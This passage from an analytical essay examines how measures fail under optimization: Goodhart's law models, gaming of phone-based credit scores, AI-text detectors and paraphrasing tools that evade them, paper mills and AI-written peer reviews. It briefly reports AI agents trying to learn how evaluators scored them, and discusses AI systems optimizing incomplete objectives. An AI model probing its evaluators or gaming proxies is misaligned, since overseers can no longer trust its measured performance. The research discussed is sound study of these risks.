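The program has since returned on a smaller scale. Jerving (2026) reports in *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* that the canceled contract was worth $236.8 million and was due to run until 2029. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation promised $39 million over three years, or $13 million a year. That is a little over a quarter of the earlier annual cost, though other donors and the surveyed countries also contribute. By February 2026 the program had 16 surveys in progress and a smaller staff. Some countries had delayed their surveys, and others had stopped contacting the program.

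The program has also paused the revision of its core questionnaire, which it normally carries out every five years. This could matter as much as the number of surveys, because a new kind of harm may not appear in the data until someone adds a question about it. A satellite model trained on surveys up to 2024 could still produce a wealth map for 2030 in a few hours, but without new surveys, nobody could tell whether new roofs and roads still indicated wealth as they used to.

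Richer countries have similar problems. In 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting prices for its consumer price index in Buffalo, New York; Lincoln, Nebraska; and Provo, Utah, because it lacked the resources. Other surveys have enough staff, but too few people answer them. In the early 2010s, about 90 percent of the households asked to take part in the Bureau's monthly employment survey did so, but by 2025 fewer than 70 percent did. In the UK, the response rate of the Labour Force Survey fell from just under 40 percent before the pandemic to about 17 percent in 2023. That October, the Office for National Statistics suspended the unemployment figures based on it.

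Low response can bias the labels. Suppose 4 percent of the people who answer a survey are unemployed, compared with 6 percent of those who don't. If 90 percent answer, the true rate is 4.2 percent, and the survey's figure of 4 percent is nearly right. If only 17 percent answer, the true rate is about 5.7 percent, but the survey's figure is still 4 percent. Statisticians can remove some of this error by giving more weight to groups that answer less often, such as young people, but that doesn't correct for differences within each group between people who answer and people who don't. Prediction-powered inference would worsen the problem, because it would adjust accurate AI predictions to match the biased answers and then produce a smaller margin of error.

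Money could solve some of these problems quickly. The Demographic and Health Surveys cost less per year than many single aid projects, and a statistics office can hire people to collect prices. After the suspension, the UK office enlarged its sample and resumed interviewing people at home. That reduces bias only if it reaches people who would not otherwise have answered. Payments may persuade some of them, but in online surveys they also attract people who have an AI agent answer for them.

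More money helps less where experts disagree about what they are measuring. The two raters in the interview study by Guven and colleagues often disagreed about how specific an answer was. Hiring more raters would average out random differences but would not correct a mistake they all shared. Later spending also cannot fully replace a survey that was never done. In 2028, an interviewer can ask a mother which of her children were born or died in 2025, but cannot go back and weigh a child who was two that year.

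## How a measure behaves when it becomes a target

Fresh assessments by teachers can reveal that a measure has failed, but usually only after the district has acted on it for a while. The optimists' second premise is that the new measures will stay accurate when AI systems optimize for them, and it would help to know in advance which ones will. Much of the formal work on this question extends the simple model used for the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, in which a measure is the goal plus an error (*M = G + E*).

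The average size of the error matters less than how extreme the rare errors are and what happens to the things the measure leaves out.

### Averaging several measures

If the goal and the error are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the real share of any selected lead is

*real share = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(E))*

When real differences and measurement error have equal variances, the real share of a lead is 0.5, so half of a tutoring program's 20-point lead is real. If the district adds a writing sample, a conversation and a teacher's rating, each with as much error as the test but from unrelated causes, averaging the four measures divides the error variance by four. The real share rises to 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8, so 16 points of a 20-point lead are real.

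This works much less well if the measures share errors. If the errors of any two measures have a correlation of *r*, the average of *n* measures has an error variance of

*Var(E) × (r + (1 − r)/n)*

Adding measures shrinks only the second term. With *r* at 0.5, four measures give a real share of 0.62, and an unlimited number would give 0.67, the same as two independent measures. So a district that uses ten AI raters needs to know how often they make the same mistakes. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) gives a simpler example, in which testing pupils in more subjects does not protect the results if they cheat on tests.

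When true quality and measurement error are both normally distributed, wider searches bring diminishing gains but do no harm. Suppose each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring of 100 programs will score about 35 points above average and be about 18 points better in true quality. The highest-scoring of a million will score about 69 points above average and be about 34 points better. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign". The score gradually stops showing which of the very top programs is best, but their average quality keeps rising. They show that this also holds when the error is related to the goal, provided the error varies less than the goal does.

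### Errors with heavy tails

Choosing the program with the highest score does less harm when errors are normally distributed, because very large errors almost never occur. Suppose instead that one program in 10,000 has by chance found a fault in the grading software that adds 200 points to its pupils' scores. If the district tries 100 programs, probably none will have the fault, and the winner will still be about 18 points better than average. If it tries 10,000, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has the fault, and such a program will win however badly it teaches. The expected real gain drops to about 11 points, although the winning score is usually far higher.

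The district would do better to choose at random among the top 100 of its 10,000 programs. Only about one of those 100 would rank there because of the fault, so the real gain would be about 19 points. AI researchers call a system that chooses this way a quantilizer. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) favor such designs over relying on training alone to give a powerful AI the right values.

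*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies errors that follow a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which extreme values are rare but not vanishingly so. Under one such law, an error twice as large is only sixteen times as rare. Suppose true quality runs from 0 to 1 and the district accepts only programs that score at least 3. A perfect program then needs an error of at least 2, and a worthless one needs an error of at least 3. Under this law, errors above any threshold average a third more than the threshold. Accepted perfect programs therefore score 3.67 on average and accepted worthless ones score 4, so the worst programs that pass have the highest average score. As the district raises its threshold, the average quality of accepted programs first climbs, then falls sharply, and ends at the level random choice would give.

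El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for errors like these. If the correlation between measure and goal is *ρ*, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Even with a correlation of 0.99, which is very high for a test, the rule implies that the district should not select fewer than the top 14 percent. To select the top 1 percent safely, it would need a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors were normal, 0.99 would be enough to select the top one in several billion. Researchers validating the measure on ordinary programs could find the same correlation in both cases, so they might not notice the problem.

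One of their simulations shows how this could happen. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. The designers' measure of satisfaction accurately reflects the user's original tastes but underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the measure correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the version with the highest measured satisfaction produced less than 2 percent as much true satisfaction as the best version.

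Heavy tails can also help. If a few teaching methods are vastly better than the rest, and errors are less extreme, a very high score most likely reflects a better method. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, examined two models that developers use to predict human ratings of a chatbot's answers, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are too. Their proof that light-tailed errors are safe also assumes that errors are unrelated to quality, which they doubt is true in practice. A cap on scores is a simpler protection, because an error can't add more than 100 points to a test marked out of 100.

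Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can work out beforehand where a measure will break, because that would require knowing its errors and therefore the goal itself. They conclude that developers should limit how hard they optimize general-purpose AI, and they consider the harmful case a plausible default. The theorems they rely on cover only particular distributions, so the claim about the default is a judgment. They are right that the breaking point is hard to predict, but people do not always need to predict it. Before adopting a winning program, the district could have teachers assess its pupils, and the teachers would soon discover that the 200 extra points were false. This safeguard fails if the harm takes years to appear, or if an AI system acts on the measure before anyone checks.

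### What happens to tasks that nobody measures

A measure with no random error can still do harm if it covers only part of the goal. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed workers with several tasks, some of which their employer cannot measure. Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between reading practice, which a test measures, and encouraging curiosity, which nothing measures. Without a bonus, the teacher has no financial reason to favor either and spends five hours on each, as the district asks. If the district adds a bonus for test scores, each hour spent on curiosity means a smaller bonus. Suppose also that the value of the teaching is the product of the hours spent on each task. That value is 5 × 5 = 25 without the bonus, but it falls to 12 × 0 = 0 if the teacher responds to the bonus by working twelve hours, all on reading. The district may therefore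 do best by offering no bonus.

More accurate measurement can make this worse. When a job has only one task, an employer should reward results more strongly as the measure improves, because the worker's pay then depends less on luck. A district that applied this rule to its teachers would raise the bonus when AI made the reading test more accurate, and teachers would spend even less time encouraging curiosity. The larger bonus causes this harm, so the district could avoid it by leaving the bonus unchanged when the test improves.

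Teachers may reduce the effect because many of them care about curiosity and encourage it without being paid to. An AI tutor trained only on test scores has no such reason to encourage it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes choosing an AI system's objective as closely related to this problem of designing incentives.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system whose objective includes only some of the features people value, in a world where limited resources force trade-offs. It proves that if the system settles into a stable state, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, because lowering an omitted feature frees resources that the system can use to improve the features in its objective.

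"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Suppose these start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, for a total value of 16, none can go below zero, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, optimization could at first raise the total to 20, with all four at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to 14.1.

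In this example, wider measurement helps, as the optimists claim. The final total is 10 with one feature in the objective, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. But this result depends on the floor of zero. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a world with two features, *x* and *y*, whose total value is *x + y* and where 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. If *y* cannot go below zero, a system that maximizes *x* ends with *x* at 4.25 and *y* at 0. If *y* could fall to −10, the system would push it there, giving up 10 units of *y* to raise *x* by 0.07, to 4.32.

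One omitted feature can therefore outweigh many measured ones if it can get bad enough. This suggests that a district with a good reading test should fund a crude measure of children's mental health before improving the test. Manheim likewise argues that even rough or biased measures of neglected outcomes can be very valuable.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concludes that optimizing an incomplete objective eventually does unlimited harm, but Neth objects that it applies only if some omitted feature can fall far enough. In an example where neither *x* nor *y* can fall below zero and both start at 2, optimizing *x* raises the total from 4 to 4.25. The theorem also doesn't cover views on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although incomplete objectives can clearly cause harm on those views too. Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some unmeasured feature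 is now above its minimum, and things would be worse than today if it fell to that minimum, whatever else improved. When this condition holds, fully optimizing the measure must leave people worse off than when they started. Most parents would probably accept the condition for their children's sleep or friendships. Both results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm would begin.

Covering every feature isn't enough either. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that controls two railroad switches. It agrees with people about the value of three of the four settings, but gives the highest value to the fourth, in which two trains crash. With many more switches, a check could find agreement on almost every setting and still miss the one a strong optimizer would choose. The example shows that a disastrous objective can pass a strict check, but not that training is likely to produce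 one.

### Correcting the objective repeatedly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a result that favors the optimists. If people revise the objective at regular intervals, each time including the features that matter most at that moment, every step improves things. This holds mainly if the system does not waste resources and does not change the world too much between revisions. The second condition is the premise about pace in mathematical form. Suppose a set of measures remains a safe guide until the tutors have changed ten hours of a pupil's monthly timetable. The district then has ten weeks to revise the measures if the tutors change one hour a week, but only one week if they change ten.

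Neth objects that people would have to know how much each feature matters in every new situation, which means measuring the things they used a proxy to avoid measuring. The objection is strong for things that nobody can measure but weaker for things that are only expensive to measure. A district could, for example, interview a few hundred families in depth each term and use what it learned to choose the next term's cheap measures. Neth suggests a less demanding approach of stopping optimization whenever things seem to be getting worse. This requires knowing only whether things are getting better or worse, but people must notice the decline in time and still be able to stop.

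### How people in Kenya responded to a scoring rule

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports a field test of whether a scoring rule can be designed to account for gaming. Many lenders in Kenya use phone records to decide who gets a small loan, and borrowers have learned what raises their limits. The researchers built an app that recorded how 1,557 Kenyans used their phones, and offered them weekly payments for changing their behavior.

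At first, each payment rewarded one randomly chosen behavior, for example with 3 shillings for every text sent. People's responses showed how hard each behavior was to fake. In the researchers' model, the cost of faking a behavior rises with the square of the change, so payment changes the number of texts, which are cheap to send, much more than the number of calls.

Later, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed they had a high income. Some faced a standard rule, built from the behaviors that best predicted income before anyone had a reason to fake them. Others faced a robust rule that also accounted for the cost of faking. The first column of numbers below is based on the estimated costs, and the other two show how much each rule paid or deducted per action.

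| Behavior | Extra actions a week if each earned 1 cent | Standard rule (cents) | Robust rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 1.7 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 29 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 26 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 17 | 0 | −0.121 |

When participants could see the rule, the typical error in the payment for income was $3.87 with the standard rule and $3.66 with the robust one. Across income, intelligence and phone activity, the robust rule cut the error by 13 percent, from $4.93 to $4.31. Keeping the rules secret also reduced the error. Participants who did not know the rule for income often changed their behavior in the wrong direction, for instance by making fewer calls. Compared with keeping the standard rules secret, revealing them raised the error by 23 percent, while using public robust rules instead raised it by only 8 percent.

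These gains are modest, and the income measure was already poor, since phone use explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income. The comparison of public rules also uses fewer than 500 weekly results. The experiment is stronger evidence that researchers can estimate how hard it is to fake behavior than that a good measure would stay accurate under heavy use.

People also adapt outside experiments. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Indonesia, where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey. They also cite one in Chile, where stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish helped vendors learn how the enforcement worked and get around it.

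People can evade satellite alerts for illegal clearing in the Amazon in the same way. If the alerts cover only clearings larger than 25 hectares, someone who wants 100 hectares can clear five separate plots of 20. But a growing share of small clearings would not prove that this was happening, because the share would also rise if the alerts stopped large ranchers and missed small farmers, even if nobody switched to smaller plots. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to track individual properties, using images sharp enough to show small plots, and check whether owners who once cleared large areas had started clearing small ones.

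### If AI makes faking cheaper

The Kenyan experiment supports the optimists by showing that designers can find out what each part of a measure costs to fake and rely more on the expensive parts. They may not need an experiment to do this. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, from researchers to online workers, to predict how participants would respond to payments. Their predictions implied costs that were too low but had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

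AI can make faking easier. A person needs hours to send a thousand texts, but an AI agent does not. In the paper's model, if faking becomes ten times easier and the rule stays the same, people do ten times as much of it. If everyone faked equally well, all the scores would move together and the ranking would stay the same, though everyone would have wasted some effort. But people differ in skill, and the paper estimates that someone at the 90th percentile finds faking 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

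Differences in how much people fake add error to a measure. Suppose true differences between people have a variance of 100, and differences in faking add a variance of 4. The real share of one person's measured lead over another is then 100/104, or 96 percent. If faking becomes ten times easier for everyone and the differences in faking grow tenfold, the variance they add grows a hundredfold to 400, and the real share falls to 20 percent. AI might narrow the differences in faking if everyone had an equally good agent, but it would widen them if only some people did.

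One of the researchers' simulations is relevant to cases where the cost of faking behavior falls after designers have estimated it. They built a robust rule using cost estimates that were double the true values and that ignored how faking one behavior affects the cost of faking another. The rule's average squared error was 10.8, compared with 1.9 for a rule based on the true costs and almost 4,000 for a standard rule. Updating the rule after people had adapted reduced the error to 4.4, and a second update reduced it to 2.5. A robust rule can therefore still help after costs halve, especially if designers keep updating it. But the researchers chose this example to show how badly standard rules can fail. The robust rule is also less accurate when nobody fakes anything, with an error of 9.2 compared with 0.3 for the standard rule.

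A robust rule shifts weight from behaviors that are easy to fake to ones that are hard to fake, so it fails if AI makes all of them easy. Phone records could become easy to fake, because two AI agents could call each other all day. Other measures are safer, since someone who wants to mislead a satellite by putting a metal roof on a house still has to install the roof. A pupil who has to work through new problems alone with a teacher may find that the easiest way to appear to understand fractions is to learn them. The optimists' lesson therefore holds best for measures tied to materials, supervised performance or the independent actions of other people, and these are often the measures that AI has done least to make easy to fake.

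Keeping a measure secret protects it only temporarily. Manheim notes that people can infer a hidden measure from who receives the rewards, and the evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had tried to find out how their evaluators scored them. Choosing the measure at random afterwards is more reliable because it works even if everyone knows the options. If the district published twelve kinds of assessment and drew one at the end of the year, its tutors would have to prepare pupils for all twelve. Families might consider the draw unfair, and it would not stop a tutor from using a trick that worked on every assessment.

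## Detecting AI-written text and fake research papers

Text is one of the easiest things to fake with AI. A school district that grades essays relies on writing being hard work, as does a journal that treats a careful manuscript as a sign of careful research. Researchers had built detectors for machine-written text by 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the public record is long enough to show how well detection keeps up with generation.

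### How detectors work

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking from the likely ones. Statistical detectors run a passage through a language model and calculate how probable its words are on average. After "The children opened their", for example, a model gives "books" a high probability and "umbrellas" a low one. A passage with few improbable words is more likely to come from a machine. According to The Decoder, the commercial detector GPTZero also measures how much predictability varies within a text, because language models tend to write more uniformly than people. Another test rewords the passage slightly and checks whether it becomes less probable, as AI text tends to. Statistical tests need no training examples, but they work best with access to the model that wrote the text, which a teacher or an editor rarely has.

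To build a classifier, developers collect human and AI texts and train a neural network to tell them apart. The network can use patterns that nobody has described, but it may need retraining when a new language model comes out.

The developer of a language model can add a watermark to its text as evidence that the model wrote it. In one popular scheme, a secret rule uses each word to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list for the next word, and the model favors green words. If the two lists are equally long, a person who doesn't know the rule will choose green words about half the time, so 200 words of human writing will contain about 100 green words, give or take 7. The probability that a person would use 140 or more by chance is below one in ten million.

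*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) cites a test in which a watermarking scheme caught 99.8 percent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written news articles. The paper points out that all the major developers would have to use watermarks, because a cheat could otherwise choose a model without one.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any detector, however clever. It connects two quantities. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The second is the total variation distance, or TV, between AI and human writing. To find it, one considers every possible set of texts, compares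 how often AI and people produce a text from that set, and takes the largest difference. If 55 percent of AI texts and 45 percent of human texts contain a semicolon, and no other set shows a larger difference, TV is 0.1. The limit is

*AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2*

With a TV of 0.1, this gives 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

Because the texts a detector flags form a set, the share of AI texts it catches can exceed the share of human texts it wrongly flags by at most TV. With a TV of 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of human texts can catch at most 11 percent of AI texts. To catch 90 percent of AI texts at the same error rate on human texts, it needs a TV of at least 0.89. Applying this limit at every threshold gives the formula.

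Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to become harder because more advanced models can imitate human writing better. They found that larger versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, produced text more like ordinary web pages than smaller versions did. This part of their argument is less certain because GPT-2 only continued text in the style of the web, whereas developers train today's chatbots to give helpful answers, often in a recognizable style. A more capable chatbot could therefore produce text that is less like ordinary human writing.

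Chakraborty and colleagues replied that the limit is too pessimistic when a detector can examine more than one text. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*, summarize the argument. Unless AI and human writing are exactly alike, the TV between large collections of each approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of independent texts needed to reach a given AUROC is roughly proportional to

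*(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUROC))*

so halving TV means collecting four times as many texts. Suppose a social media account has published 500 independent posts, and semicolons are the only clue. A person would use one in about 225 posts and an AI in about 275. A cutoff of 250 would misjudge only about one account in 80.

Longer texts make detection easier for the same reason. But a teacher often has a single short essay, and the pupil may have written half of it without AI. A journal editor has a longer text, but the author may have used another program to disguise it.

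### How well detectors work in 2026

Sadasivan and colleagues showed in 2023 that paraphrasing can hide AI-written text from detectors. They had one AI model paraphrase another's text up to five times. With a watermark detector set to wrongly flag 1 percent of human texts, the share of watermarked passages it caught fell from 99.3 to 9.7 percent. The AUROC of a statistical detector fell from 0.965 to 0.252, which means it usually scored the paraphrased AI text as more human-like than real human text. Human raters gave high marks to 89 percent of one paraphraser's output for grammar or text quality, and to 70 percent for keeping the original content.

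Commercial detectors have since become much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, matched 1,992 human passages with AI versions from each of four models. The three commercial detectors they tested wrongly flagged no more than 2.4 percent of human passages in any genre and missed no more than 7 percent of AI passages. An older, free detector wrongly flagged between 31 and 78 percent of human passages. The researchers set each detector's threshold using the same passages they tested it on, so these results are probably a little better than a school would get.

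They also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a program that rewrites AI text to look human. GPTZero then missed about half or more of the passages in most genres, while Pangram, another of the three detectors, still caught nearly all the longer ones. So paraphrasing no longer defeats every detector, but it makes the choice of detector much more important.

The research organization Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on 495 passages that 99 authors wrote before 2022 and 594 passages that three leading AI models wrote. The models wrote 297 of these from a simple prompt, such as a request for a short story about a lost dog. For the other 297, the model first read five passages by one of the 99 authors and then imitated that author's style.

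| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Simple AI texts missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | under 1% | 18% | 29% |

The results for simple prompts imply a total variation distance close to 1, so ordinary chatbot prose remains very different from human prose despite years of progress. But Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific imitations by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and making the imitations took only five samples and a request, with no special software. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing programs or editing by hand, which might have hidden more. These misses do not prove that the texts were indistinguishable from human writing, because a better detector might have caught them.

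Even a small rate of false alarms can make a detector unfit for accusing individuals. Suppose pupils in a district hand in 10,000 essays, 500 of them written by AI. A detector that catches 90 percent of AI essays and wrongly flags 4 percent of human ones will flag 450 AI essays and 380 human ones, so nearly half of the accusations will be false.

A detector with no false alarms in 495 passages is much safer, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent, which would mean 57 innocent pupils flagged in this example. That upper limit is slightly optimistic because each author contributed five passages, so the passages are not fully independent. Jabarian and Imas suggest that a school first decide what rate of false accusations it can accept, then choose the detector that misses the least AI text within that limit.

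Detectors are better at estimating how common AI text is, because an analyst can correct for known error rates:

*true AI share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of AI text caught − false alarm rate)*

If the same detector flagged 12 percent of another set of essays, the estimated AI share would be 0.08/0.86, or about 9 percent. The district can make this estimate without knowing which pupils cheated. But the estimate will be too low if pupils have started asking AI to imitate their own style and the district still assumes that the detector catches 90 percent of AI-written essays.

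### How paper mills work

A paper mill is a business that sells mass-produced, low-quality or invented research papers. Its customers want to be listed as authors because many employers and funders judge scientists by what they publish. The number of publications is a proxy for scientific contribution, and mills raise that number without contributing to science. In a survey of medical residents in southwest China, 47 percent admitted to buying or selling papers, having someone else write their papers, or writing papers for others.

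*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) reports that paper mills appear to produce papers in batches, often reusing the same images. Brokers then place the papers in journals, sometimes with editors' help. The researchers traced shared images through 2,213 papers and found that linked papers tended to appear in the same years and with the same publishers. Duplicated images suggest that the studies did not happen as described, yet journals had retracted only 34 percent of the papers.

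At *PLOS ONE*, a large journal, the researchers flagged 45 editors, 0.25 percent of the total, for unusual links to retracted or criticized papers. These editors had handled 1.3 percent of the journal's articles but 30 percent of those it later retracted. Most had also written articles that the journal retracted.

Mills and brokers also adapt to enforcement. Databases such as Scopus can remove a journal from their index, and the journal then becomes nearly worthless to customers whose employers count only indexed publications. Richardson and colleagues followed ARDA, a company whose website lists journals in which it guarantees publication. Scopus later removed a third of the indexed journals on ARDA's 2020 list, compared with 0.5 percent of all the journals it indexed. ARDA dropped a group of removed journals and added new ones, and its list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in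 March 2024.

Suspected paper mill products have doubled every 1.5 years, retractions every 3.3 years and all publications every 15 years. Over a decade, those rates would multiply suspect papers by about 100, retractions by 8 and all papers by 1.6. If the trends continued, retractions per suspect paper would halve about every 2.75 years. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that part of the growth may reflect more people looking for fraud, but add that experts believe most paper mill products remain undetected.

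Lagidze (2026), in *In the early 2000s about one in a hundred published cancer research*, reports that the share of cancer papers with signs of coming from a paper mill rose from about one in a hundred in the early 2000s to nearly one in six by 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so most of this growth did not need modern AI, and templates, copied images and cheap labor were enough to produce it.

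AI may now remove some of the clues that investigators rely on. Paper mills that disguised copied text with automatic synonyms left strange "tortured phrases" in place of standard scientific terms, but a good language model can reword text without producing them. Screening has also improved. In July 2026, Lacsina reported in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* on a tool that had flagged a quarter of a million papers. A flag is a reason to investigate a paper but doesn't prove that it is fake.

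Late detection does harm because other people use the papers in the meantime. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. A retraction does not automatically correct a guideline that doctors already follow.

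### Formulaic papers from real data

Some worthless papers contain no fraud that a screening tool could find. Public health surveys often publish hundreds of measurements on thousands of people. An author can pick one disease and one possible cause, run a standard statistical test, and have AI write up the result. Pairing 20 diseases with 100 possible causes allows 2,000 such papers. If none of the links were real, about 100 would still pass the usual 5 percent test for statistical significance.

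Each of those 100 papers could use genuine data and report its calculation correctly. A reviewer would need to know how many other combinations the author, or other authors, had tried to see the problem. In October 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) listed a report that AI was flooding medical journals with "meaningless" research. The site published an article on the misuse of open data the same week. Detecting AI text would be a poor defense, because it would also flag honest researchers who use AI to improve their English.

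### AI-written peer reviews

Journals and conferences rely on other researchers to review papers before publication, and AI now writes many of these peer reviews. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a classifier on human reviews from 2021 and comparable AI reviews. They applied it to later reviews for ICLR, a large AI conference, and the journal *Nature Communications*.

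| Year | ICLR reviews classed as AI | *Nature Communications* reviews classed as AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

The classifier flagged almost none of the reviews in the first two rows, which were written when few reviewers could have used AI, so false alarms probably do not explain the later rise. Pangram, which has an interest in the result because it sells its detector, reached a similar figure for ICLR 2026. It classed 21 percent of reviews, or 15,899, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half.

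The true shares may well be higher. Shen and Wang cite a survey of 1,600 academics in which more than half had used AI while reviewing, though perhaps often only to polish their own judgments. Detectors can also miss fully AI-written reviews. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites a biomedical study in which detectors classified 82.8 percent of AI reviews as human-written.

None of these figures show that the AI reviews were worse, and a careful AI review could be more useful than a hurried human one. But an editor who receives three reviews may think three experts have read the paper when two of the reviewers pasted it into the same chatbot.

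### When AI use becomes normal

Caparelli Piochi's *Credit Where Credit Is Due* compares estimates of how often researchers use AI with how often they disclose it. AI helped with an estimated 9 to 16 percent of computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, but fewer than 3 percent disclosed it. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked a week of new papers in two areas of mathematics for statements about AI use, aiming to remind authors of their responsibility to report their methods properly.

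As more honest authors write with AI, AI text becomes a weaker sign of fraud, so even a perfect detector of AI text becomes less useful for finding fake papers. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 submissions are fake and AI wrote 90 of those. If honest authors used AI to write 5 percent of the 900 genuine papers, the detector flags 135 papers, of which two thirds are fake. If they used it to write half of the genuine papers, the detector flags 540, of which only one in six is fake.

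In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that mathematics journals and conferences should require authors to describe their AI use in detail. Kretschmer discloses using AI to find and check facts, recall words and help with the bibliography, but not to write any of the text. Such a statement can show reviewers where to look for mistakes, but it offers little protection against paper mills, which can lie about their AI use as easily as about their data. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* reports that AI-written papers are already inundating the editorial boards of many journals.

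For research, checking whether the content is true is more useful than checking whether AI wrote it. Mathematicians can sometimes have a computer check a proof, whoever wrote it. Authorship still matters for a pupil's essay or a survey answer, because the text is supposed to show a particular person's ability or opinions. Schools can have pupils write in the classroom, which is probably more reliable than any detector.

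### Using AI to check the claims

Several 2026 projects use AI to check papers' claims. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) built a system that compares a paper's claims with earlier research, examines its derivations and runs its code. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers using the system found 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 without it, and spent 74 percent less time. They therefore found about six and a half times as many problems per hour, though the count does not show how serious the problems were.

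How long such a gain would last depends on how fast submissions grow. Cutting the time per paper by 74 percent lets the same reviewers handle almost four times as many papers. If submissions doubled every 15 years, as publications have, that would be enough for about 29 years. If they doubled every year and a half, as suspected paper mill products have, it would be enough for less than three years.

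*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* proposes making papers easier to check by publishing a "blueprint" alongside each one. The blueprint lists the paper's claims, evidence, assumptions and definitions and records how they connect, so that a person or an AI system could check one link at a time. An author usually knows which evidence supports which claim, but without a blueprint every reader has to reconstruct this from pages of prose.

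If a blueprint took an author ten hours to prepare and saved each reader three, it would save time overall once four people had read the paper. Plausible nonsense would also take somewhat more work to produce. But authors have little reason to do the extra work unless journals require it, and an AI system could presumably learn to fill in a convincing blueprint too. The proposal includes a prototype but no evidence yet that blueprints speed up checking.

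*Peerify* (2026) tests whether AI can check reviewers' statements against the paper they are reviewing. This would help an editor with a hurried or AI-written review, but current methods still struggle with statements that are ambiguous, interpretive or only partly supported. *Do Methods Support the Claims?* (2026) uses AI to compare the claims of novelty in a paper's introduction with what its methods section describes. The AI is meant to assist human reviewers, not replace them.

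Checks limited to a paper and its accompanying code and data can expose exaggeration and carelessness, but they are much less effective at detecting fabrication. A paper mill can write a methods section that fits its claims perfectly and supply code that runs without errors on made-up data. To catch this, someone has to inspect the original records, ask the hospital whether the patients existed, or repeat the experiment.

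## Whether checking a result in the world is easier than producing it

Repeating an experiment to check a paper can take as long as the original work. Many AI researchers nevertheless expect that in most fields checking a result will be easier than producing it, and much of the optimism about AI-assisted measurement depends on this. If they are right, people can leave the difficult work to AI and stay in control by checking the results.

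### Why checking is often easier

The clearest examples come from mathematics and computing. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed answer takes a split second. Roughly, NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and P is the class of those that are also quick to solve. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, but most computer scientists believe they do.

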